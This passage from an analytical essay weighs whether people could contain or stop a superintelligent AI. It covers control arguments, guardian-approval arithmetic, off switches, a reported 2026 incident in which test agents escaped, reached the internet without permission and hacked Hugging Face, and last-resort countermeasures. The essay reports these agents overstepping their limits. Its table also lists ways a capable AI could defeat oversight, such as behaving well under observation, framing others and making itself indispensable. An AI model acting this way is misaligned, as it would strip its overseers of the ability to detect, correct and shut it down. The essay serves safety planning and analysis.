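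A superintelligence trying to escape would presumably write programs of the second kind, so the results for random programs are not very reassuring. But one of the seven losing checkers refused every program, and its mistake was to refuse one that would then have done nothing. A gatekeeper that refuses whenever it is unsure would likewise refuse such programs. This rule would make it less useful, and people who wanted the work done might then relax the rule, which is the failure MIRI expects.

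Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs would be no use for the purposes people have in mind. Engineers can verify software that schedules trains, but a machine that is to help with epidemics and poverty needs a general programming language and the whole state of the world as its input. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no method can settle whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but argue that developers could build systems from a finite set of operations already proven to be aligned, and could require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Developers instead make today's leading models by training them on huge amounts of data, and nobody has shown that a system assembled from proven parts could be as capable.

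The defenders have a bigger difficulty in specifying what to prove. Pérez-Acle's forbidden operation is a single specified event, not harm in general. A proof that a program will never open a particular valve doesn't cover an email that persuades an engineer to open it. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed at the start that this problem was solved, but it probably matters more in practice than the halting problem.

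### Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontrollable

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the much broader claim that advanced AI can never be fully controllable. He criticizes researchers for assuming that the control problem has a solution when nobody has proved that it does. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself.

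He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it waits for no order and takes the passenger to the gym, having decided that exercise would do them good.

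Yampolskiy argues that people lose safety with a car that follows orders literally, control with a car that decides what is best for them, and some of each with the two cars in between.

Yampolskiy's proof that explicit control fails uses the order "Disobey!", which a machine violates whether it obeys or disobeys. The logic is sound, but very little follows from it. A person could not carry out the order either, and a machine that did nothing when given contradictory instructions would be uncontrolled in Yampolskiy's sense but harmless.

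Yampolskiy's argument depends mostly on his standard of success, which requires 100% certainty of both safety and control. He defends it by saying that where existential harm is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". But safety seems to come in degrees, because a lower annual risk greatly improves the chance of survival over time. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If it is 0.01% a year, the chance is about 99%. Neither arrangement is perfectly safe, but almost anyone would prefer the second. Yampolskiy is right that small risks add up and that people cannot learn from an extinction, which is a reason to demand a very low risk. But he concedes most of what a supporter of containment wants when he says elsewhere that people could give up some capability in return for some control, and that the resulting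 system could be very beneficial with only a limited degree of risk.

Yampolskiy also draws on control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people could not regulate a superintelligence because they could not model one. But a regulator can be useful without being optimal. For example, a farmer can fence in a bull without modeling its mind.

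He quotes another writer's argument that is harder to answer. Even if a developer produced a provably safe system, somebody could alter a copy to remove the protections, or build a different system without any. Perfect containment in one laboratory does not protect against a careless laboratory elsewhere. No theorem about computers would settle this problem, because it depends on what people do.

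### When the less expert are in charge

People routinely direct others who know more than they do. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) lists shareholders and their chief executive, citizens and their officials, and car owners and their mechanics. Economists call whoever gives the instructions the principal and whoever carries them out the agent. The two may want different things, and the principal often can't see what the agent is doing. Yet a car owner who can't tell whether the gearbox needs replacing can ask a second mechanic, go to court or take the car elsewhere next time, and voters can remove a government even if they couldn't have drafted its budget.

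Controlling an agent always has costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Jensen and Meckling's 1976 analysis of these costs to AI. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on proving itself trustworthy, and the principal still bears a residual loss because the agent's decisions differ from those the principal would have made. Giving an AI agent wider powers saves on monitoring but increases the residual loss, because more of its actions can go wrong. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes the same tension from a legal perspective, since a principal who controls an agent too tightly loses the benefit of having one.

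Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these losses would become catastrophic if agents were far more intelligent than their principals. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable targets, until nobody can correct their course. The economist Robin Hanson objected that research on principals and agents gives no reason to expect agency problems to get so much worse as agents get smarter. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed that research in 2020 and concluded that it does not settle the disagreement. Economists have seldom modelled an agent much more capable than its principal, and their models generally assume that the principal can enforce a contract.

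The comparison with AI depends on the assumption about contracts. Shareholders can dismiss a chief executive because courts and police will enforce the decision, and no chief executive is stronger than the police. Yampolskiy quotes the economist Joshua Gans, for whom a control problem requires, among other things, that the AI has more power than the person who created it. Armies meet that condition, unlike mechanics. Governments usually succeed in directing armies they could never defeat, but soldiers who stop accepting the arrangement can stage a coup. The everyday cases show that a lack of expertise doesn't prevent control, but they offer much less reassurance about an agent that could overpower everyone who might enforce the rules.

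Principals who use AI can't motivate it with a share of the profits, as they might a manager, but they gain other tools. They can test an artificial agent thousands of times and erase its memory after each test, which no employer can do with a job applicant. Tobias Baumann, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, points out that people can also choose the agent's internal structure, its goals and its contacts with the outside world. He calls this "complete freedom", which goes too far. Developers train current models rather than writing their goals line by line, and even written goals can have unintended results. For example, an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly may close them without fixing the problems.

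*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an extreme version of the problem, in which an agent decides exactly what its successor will look like, but the successor will be far more intelligent. The successor might be malicious, and the designer may also be unable to define what would make it non-malicious. A designer who cannot state the goal loses much of the advantage of choosing the design.

### Barriers that do not depend on being cleverer

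Bostrom divided methods of control into those that shape a system's goals and those that limit what it can do. The second group includes confining the system, running it on slow hardware, and setting tripwires that shut it down automatically if it does something suspicious. Some of these limits rest on physics or mathematics, so they do not weaken in proportion to the system's intelligence.

Physical separation is the simplest form of containment. A computer with no network connection, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, cannot send messages out just by being more intelligent. But the machine is only useful if someone carries questions in and answers out, and the Stuxnet worm reached isolated computers by being carried in.

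Cryptography protects information even when an opponent can intercept it. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would take about 11 trillion years to try them all. A more intelligent opponent would need to find a shortcut, and mathematicians have not proved that there isn't one. A one-time pad provably has no shortcut. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. An intercepted three-letter message could stand for "YES", "NOT" or any other three letters, and nothing in it favours one reading over another. A superintelligence would have to steal the key or get it from somebody who has it.

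Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but finding them from their product may take longer than anyone can wait. A person who asks a machine for the two primes can check its answer by multiplying them, without trusting the machine. Computer-checkable mathematical proofs work the same way. If the docile machine that Good imagined attached such a proof to its advice on control, people would not have to trust the machine.

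People can check only some of the answers they want from AI. No quick test shows whether a new drug will be safe after twenty years or whether a tax reform will succeed. A correct answer can also be harmful, since a design for a pathogen might pass every check that it would work. Checking answers works best in mathematics and software, where AI systems are already strong, and helps least in politics.

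### RAND's safeguards and the people who operate them

Researchers at RAND have tried to turn barriers like these into a strategy. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* raises the question of "what practical safeguards, if any, could constrain a superintelligent system". In a 2025 RAND paper, *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesise that reliable safeguards are feasible because even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Like other security engineers, they aim to make an attack slow, expensive and likely to be noticed, and they do not claim that a perfect defence is possible.

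In one example, two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, from finding stored keys to discovering new physics, the defenders take the keys offline, shield the equipment from radio signals, switch to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. Each step forces AIvan to use more time, computing power or energy, and gives the defenders a better chance of catching the attack.

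*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomes the project but finds the safeguards inadequate. It objects that human attackers have already got past separated networks and can get round cryptography by manipulating people, so nobody should expect these measures to stop a superintelligence by default. This is a fair criticism of relying on existing safeguards, but it doesn't show that better ones must fail, because most of these failures involve the people who handle the equipment or the keys, and the mathematics of a one-time pad is still sound.

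The reply's stronger objection is about scale. A secret message is about the easiest thing to protect, because Alice and Bob only have to keep it secret. A society also has to protect power stations, water supplies, weapons, laboratories and self-driving cars while keeping them in use. The reply gives the example of an AI that kills 1% of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission, and questions whether anyone could secure everything it might use to do that. It adds that a superintelligence might invent weapons that existing barriers do not address, and that repeated security reviews could take years. RAND partly agrees about timing, saying that people must develop the tools for a crisis long before it arrives. If the hardening did work, however, it would protect against any AI system, including one released by a careless company or used by a hostile state, whereas confining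 a system in its laboratory protects only against that system.

Both sides agree that people are a weak point. In the AI-box games that Yudkowsky began, one person played a confined AI and talked some of the human gatekeepers, though not all, into letting it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater answer that persuasion is never certain to work, and that a system can require several people to approve a dangerous action. If a superintelligence has a 20% chance of persuading any one guardian, and all five guardians must agree, its chance of success is:

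0.2^5 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

This assumes that the guardians' decisions are independent. They might all believe the same false report of an emergency, obey the same manager or depend on the same compromised screen. If there is a 5% chance of some common cause that defeats all of them together, the figure becomes:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00032 ≈ 0.0503, or about 5%

| Guardians who must all agree | Chance that all give way, if independent | Chance with a 5% common cause |
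|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

Adding guardians beyond the third makes very little difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Choosing guardians from separate organisations, with separate sources of information, would help far more. If that cut the chance of a common cause to 0.5%, five guardians would fail about 0.5% of the time.

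The 20% is also only an illustration. AI systems already out-persuade skilled humans when the request is modest, but nobody knows how well a superintelligence would persuade a trained guardian. If five independent guardians each had a 50% chance of giving in, all five would do so about 3% of the time. At 90% each, they would all do so 59% of the time. But with the original 20%, at least one of the five refuses in 99.97% of attempts, and anyone who refuses can raise the alarm. A lock can't do that, though the advantage depends on the guardian recognising the request as suspicious and somebody acting on the report.

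Guardians also block legitimate work. If each of the five wrongly turned down one proper request in twenty, together they would block almost a quarter of them. People also fall ill and go on holiday, so organisations often let any three out of five approve an action. If the guardians are independent and each gives way 20% of the time, requiring three approvals instead of five raises the chance of a successful attack from 0.03% to almost 6%.

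## What humanity could do after losing control

If containment fails, people can still try to resist, but under premise (3) they would fail. *Loss of control* means people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, but the loss may be partial or temporary. A company can lose track of its agents for two weeks, then find them and shut them down. Premise (3) is true only if people could not reverse the loss in time.

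### "Just switch it off"

The obvious way to deal with a dangerous computer is to turn it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, responded to a story about AI exterminating humanity by asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, though Swoboda and colleagues note that he had human misuse in mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamper-proof computer was "don't build one".

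Swoboda and colleagues combine remarks like these into what they call the checkpoints for intervention argument:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several distinct checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include whether people build the system at all, give up control of the resources it needs, fully automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and keep the ability to shut it down.
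3. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

Conclusion: people can prevent AI from becoming an existential threat by making the right decisions at these checkpoints.

People would need to stop the machine at only one checkpoint, while it would have to get past them all. This makes the argument attractive, but people could still miss every opportunity if they failed to notice their chances or couldn't act on them.

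Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence offer little protection. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets instead of asking for resources, and it could hack into weapons. It could store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to shut it down. It might also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption, or convince people that it had done so.

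They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and everyone who could build it agrees not to. Developers have repeatedly failed to predict what new models could do and still understand little about how the models work inside. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it.

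Their case against the later checkpoints is weaker if the opponent is an AGI. They infer from the definition of superintelligence that such a system would win each contest, and an AGI need not meet that definition. The order of the checkpoints is also uncertain. Companies might automate most of the economy, or governments might connect AI to weapons, years before anyone built a superintelligence. The people making those decisions would then face opposition from competitors and lobbyists rather than from a superintelligence.

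The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* similarly accepts that a superintelligence could probably stop people from pressing an off switch, but recommends several kinds of switch against a less capable system. Developers could limit how many steps an agent takes without human intervention, install cut-outs that trip when it uses too much computing power, and fit whole data centres with remote switches. Company directors and political leaders would hold switches too, so that any one of them could force a laboratory to deal with a safety concern. The United States and China might even hold switches for each other's laboratories.

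Giving shutdown switches to many people makes it more likely that somebody will act in time, but also that somebody will shut down a harmless system by mistake or threaten to do so for political advantage. Such a shutdown would be a minor nuisance for a research project but serious for a system that hospitals relied on. However many people hold the switches, they can turn off only the machines fitted with one.

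### What an off switch needs

Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching an AI off is often a practical safeguard, particularly when it runs on known machines. They argue that this depends on people being able to identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

The second assumption can fail because turning off an AI system does not always stop what it has started. Suppose the system has placed orders with factories, hired contractors and sent instructions to other companies' software. Turning it off prevents new instructions, but the factories, contractors and software will carry on with the old ones until someone stops them.

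Sienicki and Sienicki list six factors that affect whether people can intervene:

- whether they can locate the dangerous process;
- whether they can observe what it does;
- whether somebody has the authority to stop it;
- whether they can isolate or interrupt its parts;
- how far important services depend on it;
- whether independent alternatives to those services exist.

They do not try to quantify these, or their formula for power. They point out that duplication can help either side. A second, independent way of running the electricity grid makes it safer to shut down the dangerous system, while a second copy of that system makes it harder.

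They describe one possible response as a sequence: detect, understand, decide, intervene. For a threat to humanity as a whole, people would also have to keep food, water and power flowing while they intervened. That makes five steps, and a more capable opponent could interfere with each of them:

| Step | What people need | How a more capable opponent could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Monitoring that covers the system, and staff who follow up alerts | Behave well under observation, or keep each action too small to stand out |
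| Attribute | Reliable records and experts who can interpret them | Make the attack look like somebody else's |
| Decide | Clear authority, agreed thresholds and a private way to confer | Read the plans, encourage disagreement or argue for delay |
| Act | Access to every machine that matters | Operate from places that no single government or company controls |
| Keep services running | Independent backups and people who can operate them | Make itself so useful that nobody can afford to stop it |

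Sienicki and Sienicki note that a warning sign can trigger an automatic limit before anyone understands the problem, and that some safeguards block hazardous actions without detecting any specific danger. Both kinds of safeguard are especially valuable against a fast opponent, because people need time to understand a problem and agree on what to do.

### Noticing and attributing

An attack in July 2026 shows how long the first two steps can take. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including an unreleased research model, when AI agents running on them got out of the test environment. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

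| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by agents in a test. Staff investigated and advised that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over an internal service, and took it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents gained access to the public internet. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
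| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity with the attack, told Hugging Face and began to contain it. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role to the public. |

OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the break-in ended and 22 days after its staff looked into the first alert. Even earlier, around 26 May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages through an improvised board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

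The attacker was identified partly by luck. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help with what it thought was a separate problem, and the reply made it realise that the two companies were investigating the same incident. Until then, OpenAI had not known that the attacker was its own software, although it was the company best placed to find out.

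Hugging Face responded faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI (2026) also said in its first public statement that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two companies' teams connected. The defenders could shut the attacker out of their own systems without knowing who it was, but they would have needed to know that to stop it from attacking somebody else.

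Finding out why the agents behaved as they did takes longer still. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. METR acknowledges that a full investigation into the causes of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. People responding to a dangerous system would probably have to act before they knew why it was behaving as it did.

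The response times also depend heavily on OpenAI's own account. Redwood Research, which took part in METR's investigation, says the investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. In both versions, the period independently investigated ended before the days on which OpenAI detected and attributed the activity.

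A delay of one or two weeks is most dangerous when the problem is growing. If the number of copies of an AI system doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week, and deleting 127 of every 128 would only undo that week's growth. The doubling could not continue for long, because each copy would need a computer to run on, but people would have the best chance of stopping the system in the early days.

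RAND had warned about such delays a year earlier in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), which found no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs to look for. Detection relied on developers' tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models might behave differently in tests than in use. The report recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments consider making developers report incidents.

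The July attack is limited evidence about how people would fare against a superintelligence. The agents were very good at hacking but not superhuman overall, and they were not attempting a takeover. OpenAI says they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A more capable system trying to stay hidden might have escaped notice for much longer. On the other hand, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it says the protections on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. Companies that have been through one such incident should also be quicker to suspect the next.

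### Stopping while the developer still can

OpenAI was able to stop its models once it understood what had happened. It deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. It also tightened its controls, accepting that this would slow research. In August it halted training of its latest models for two weeks. Swoboda and colleagues had inferred from the failed 2023 pause that laboratories were unlikely to act responsibly when the stakes were highest. OpenAI's pause counts against the most pessimistic version of that view, since a leading developer gave up some progress without waiting for competitors to do the same.

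But it did so after a publicly embarrassing attack, and the pause was short. A pause gives people time to find out what went wrong, and its value depends on how well they use that time. Things can still go wrong when work resumes. OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, added protections over that day and the next, and restarted its tests on 7 July. A day later, the agents got onto the internet through a different weakness.

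Pausing training is also much easier than regaining control of a system that has spread. The models ran in OpenAI's own test environment, so the company could turn them off without a government's permission. No essential service depended on the research model, which OpenAI had never intended to release. Developers can evidently still stop under these conditions, but they might not be able to if copies were running on thousands of other people's computers or if the economy relied on the model's work.

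### Deciding

Even when officials know an attack is under way, they may disagree about what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Fifty participants, in groups of 11 to 14, played the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, including seven at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

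In the first half of each two-hour session, the players learned that a huge cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

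The players' recommendations in the first half depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, such as a move against Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If an AI system had acted by itself, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it could spread.

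The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess about who was responsible would have been damaging. An AI system capable of planting false evidence could exploit this by setting its opponents against each other. The players in the exercise avoided this problem because they were told who was responsible after a week. In July 2026 OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to identify its own agents as responsible, even though it had access to its own records and apparently nobody was trying to frame someone else.

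The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These would save time because officials could begin before they had established who was responsible.

Two groups also discussed whether to ask civilians for help. Some players thought the threat might justify it, perhaps even asking civilians to destroy machines that could be dangerous. Others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery. Neither group reached a consensus.

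Many players doubted that anyone could respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. That is weak evidence for premise (3), because the researchers had decided in advance how far the agents would spread. The exercise is better evidence about preparation. People with long experience of government found they had no plan for identifying and shutting down the compromised systems, no list of which infrastructure to disconnect first, and no established channel for discussing a rogue AI with China.

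Organisations also need to know when a problem becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this, and companies' published safety frameworks took different approaches. The alert of 27 June 2026 shows why a threshold matters. The staff on call traced the activity to a test and advised that the test could continue, and OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications at the time. A rule requiring staff to stop any test in which agents did something unauthorised would have left them no discretion. It would also have stopped many harmless tests, which is why companies are reluctant to adopt such rules.

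People planning a response have to confer without the opponent listening. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* illustrates this with a variant of chess in which one player sees the whole board while the other sees only their own pieces and the opponent's pawns. An AI system that had broken into phones and surveillance cameras could have a similar advantage. The post recommends that leaders use secure rooms and communication channels, so that the system has to prepare for several possible plans instead of the one they have chosen. Players in one RAND group reached the same conclusion because they thought the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications.

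### Three last resorts

If an AI system had spread around the world, turning off one data centre would not stop it. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assessed three measures that might still work. He assumed that the system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat and could survive without human maintainers. He considered only measures that could have a global effect and that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice.

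The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can damage electronics. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. They would also have to be spaced out in time, because the atmosphere must recover after each one.

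It is very uncertain how much the pulses would damage the AI system. A windowless building with metal walls can reduce a pulse to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be well shielded. Power lines are more vulnerable, so the explosions might leave cities without electricity while many of the system's computers survived. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that if people knew where the system was running, they would do better to cut the power there.

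The second option is to shut down the internet, which would prevent the system from spreading or coordinating its copies online. Vermeer considers three ways to attempt this:

- The largest network operators could stop telling other networks how to reach them. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but the US government would need control of nearly all of these operators at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.
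- The organisations that run the top level of the internet's address directory could turn it off. There are only twelve, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. But many computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would work for about another day, and the AI system might not need the directory at all.
- People could physically disconnect the places where networks meet and the cables that link continents. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of cables, however, as well as satellites and private networks.

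Vermeer thinks turning off the directory might be the most practical of these, but doubts it would stop a capable opponent. People use the directory because names are easier to remember than numbers, but a computer can easily store the numbers. None of the three methods would remove the system from machines it already occupied. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate their work.

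The third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. The other would hunt for copies of the system and delete them. A hunting program might need as much independence as its target to win, but more independence would increase the danger that people would lose control of it too. People could give the hunter entire data centres, which might be an important advantage over a rogue system that had to steal computing power wherever it could.

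Vermeer considers specialised AI more likely to work than the other two options, but highly speculative because nobody has built such programs for this purpose. He concludes that existing tools may not work against a system that has spread worldwide, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that the lack of a good remedy makes prevention more important. He also suggests using several measures together, because a system that got round one might not get round all of them.

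This is some of the best support for premise (3), but only for a particular situation. Vermeer assumed that the system was already dangerous everywhere and that the United States had to act alone. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, and attempts to deter the system or bargain with it. His conclusion therefore doesn't apply to a system that people catch while it is running in a few known places, or to a response that many governments had prepared together. Whether a crisis would reach the stage he describes depends mostly on how quickly people noticed it, and the dates from July 2026 give little reason to expect that they would notice quickly.

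### Keeping essential services running

Each of these measures would hurt people as well as the AI system. Vermeer notes that banks, emergency services, traffic control and the machinery that runs power and water systems all depend on the internet. A long internet shutdown could cause great harm even if the AI system did nothing more. If people could not bear the damage, they would have to turn the internet back on, even if they had not removed the AI system.

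A less drastic shutdown raises the same problem if an organisation can no longer do the work without the system. A more capable opponent could create and exploit this dependence by being useful, without making threats.

The players in the RAND exercise wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care in case the country's main ones could not be recovered. Sienicki and Sienicki add that backups must be independent of whatever caused the failure. For example, one attack could disable two hospital record systems on the same network, but staff who have paper forms and know how to use them could keep treating patients, though more slowly.

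This step depends less than the other four on matching the attacker's intelligence. Paper forms, hand-operated valves and food stores work equally well no matter how intelligent the attacker is. But people would have to prepare them before the crisis and keep practising with them. Companies have little commercial reason to do that, because a firm that employs people who can work without AI pays for them every year while its competitors save the money.

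## Whether other AI systems could defend humans

Premise (2), that a party cannot defend itself against a more capable one, suggests unaided people facing a machine. But by the time anyone builds AGI, people will probably have other AI systems that are nearly as capable. A householder who can't keep out a locksmith can hire a second locksmith to fit her locks. On this reply, the capability gap that matters is:

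C(D, the attacking system) − C(D, humanity with its own AI systems)

As before, D is the contest over whether the attacker gets its way. Progress in AI now raises both sides of the subtraction. The defending systems could be somewhat weaker than the attacker, because the people who control the power stations, factories and police would also help them. The hunting programs that Vermeer considered as a last resort are one form of this defence, but most proposals are for defences set up before an attack. How far the defending systems can lag behind depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend.

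### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a defender's spending in a given domain. If a country must spend $3 million to conquer a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3:1. This example, from Sean Lynn-Jones, assumes that $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the ratio can change as both sides spend more.

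A country that can afford to wall off only half its border gets little from the wall, because an invader can go round it. Doubling the budget would close the gap and make the defence far more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line did not extend along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of this in its 1940 plan. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

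They find the same pattern in software. A "zero day" is a flaw that the attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and fixes D, each searching at random. The attacker can then expect to have:

zero days = A × (N − D) / N

If the program has 100 flaws and both sides find equally many, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
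|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 25 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 75 | 19 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws, whether through more effort or AI tools, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that looking for flaws hardly helps defenders, because attackers rarely find the same ones. This is true when each side finds only ten flaws, since the defender's work then removes just one of the attacker's ten zero days. When each side finds 90, it removes 81 of the attacker's 90.

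A defender who had found all 100 flaws would be safe from attack through any of them, however intelligent the attacker was. But in the model, every flaw is equally easy to find. If five were recognisable only to the attacker's system, the attacker could still use those five no matter how much the defender spent. The capability gap would then still matter, though much less than if the defender had no AI.

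Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the search and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Dropping the second assumption helps the defender. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw both have found is no longer a zero day.

Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the pattern applies to missile defence, though it may apply to defence against swarms of drones. Some writers find history reassuring, because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons. O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between offence and defence, because an attacker so strong that its victims surrender at once may kill very few people.

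### The defenders' head start in software

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects defenders to eventually have the advantage in software. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he predicts that developers will run highly capable flaw-finding systems on their code before they release it, leaving attackers nothing to find. He admits that most security experts are less optimistic. He expects flaws to survive where people cannot say exactly what they want a program to do, or where security matters too little to justify the expense. But he thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. He adds that if a hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI could not write secure code for those systems, superintelligence would be much less powerful than people fear.

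The period before that point may be dangerous, because an attacker who gets an AI that is good at finding software flaws before defenders do will find many to exploit. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI tried to put defenders ahead by giving selected defenders earlier or wider access than the public to the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, respectively.

This helps only until attackers have something equally good. One likely source is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. The defenders' head start is roughly that lag minus the time they need to find flaws and install the fixes:

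| Time to find and install fixes | Head start if the lag is 4 months | Head start if the lag is 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months | −2 months | 1 month |
| 2 years | −20 months | −17 months |

A negative number means attackers have an equally capable model before the fix is in place. Defenders gain a month of head start for each month they have access to a closed model before its general release. If attackers steal the closed model or get past its safeguards, they may not need an open-weight model, and the head start could disappear.

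Software ranges from near the top of this table to near the bottom. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasts the Chrome browser, which is updated frequently, with the software that runs power and water systems, which can go unfixed for years or decades. Operators may be unable to interrupt the service, the supplier may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. AI can speed up the writing of a fix, but it cannot by itself get a water company to replace a controller that its staff are afraid to switch off. On these figures, early access protects browsers well but gives little protection to some of the systems people need to survive. Separating those systems from the network or having a manual backup may help more than finding flaws faster.

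The calculation also applies only if the attackers are people using a released model. If the attacker is a developer's own unreleased system, outsiders have no head start. Hugging Face, for example, could not have used OpenAI's unreleased research model to look for weaknesses in its own systems before the July 2026 attack.

### Biology and defensive acceleration

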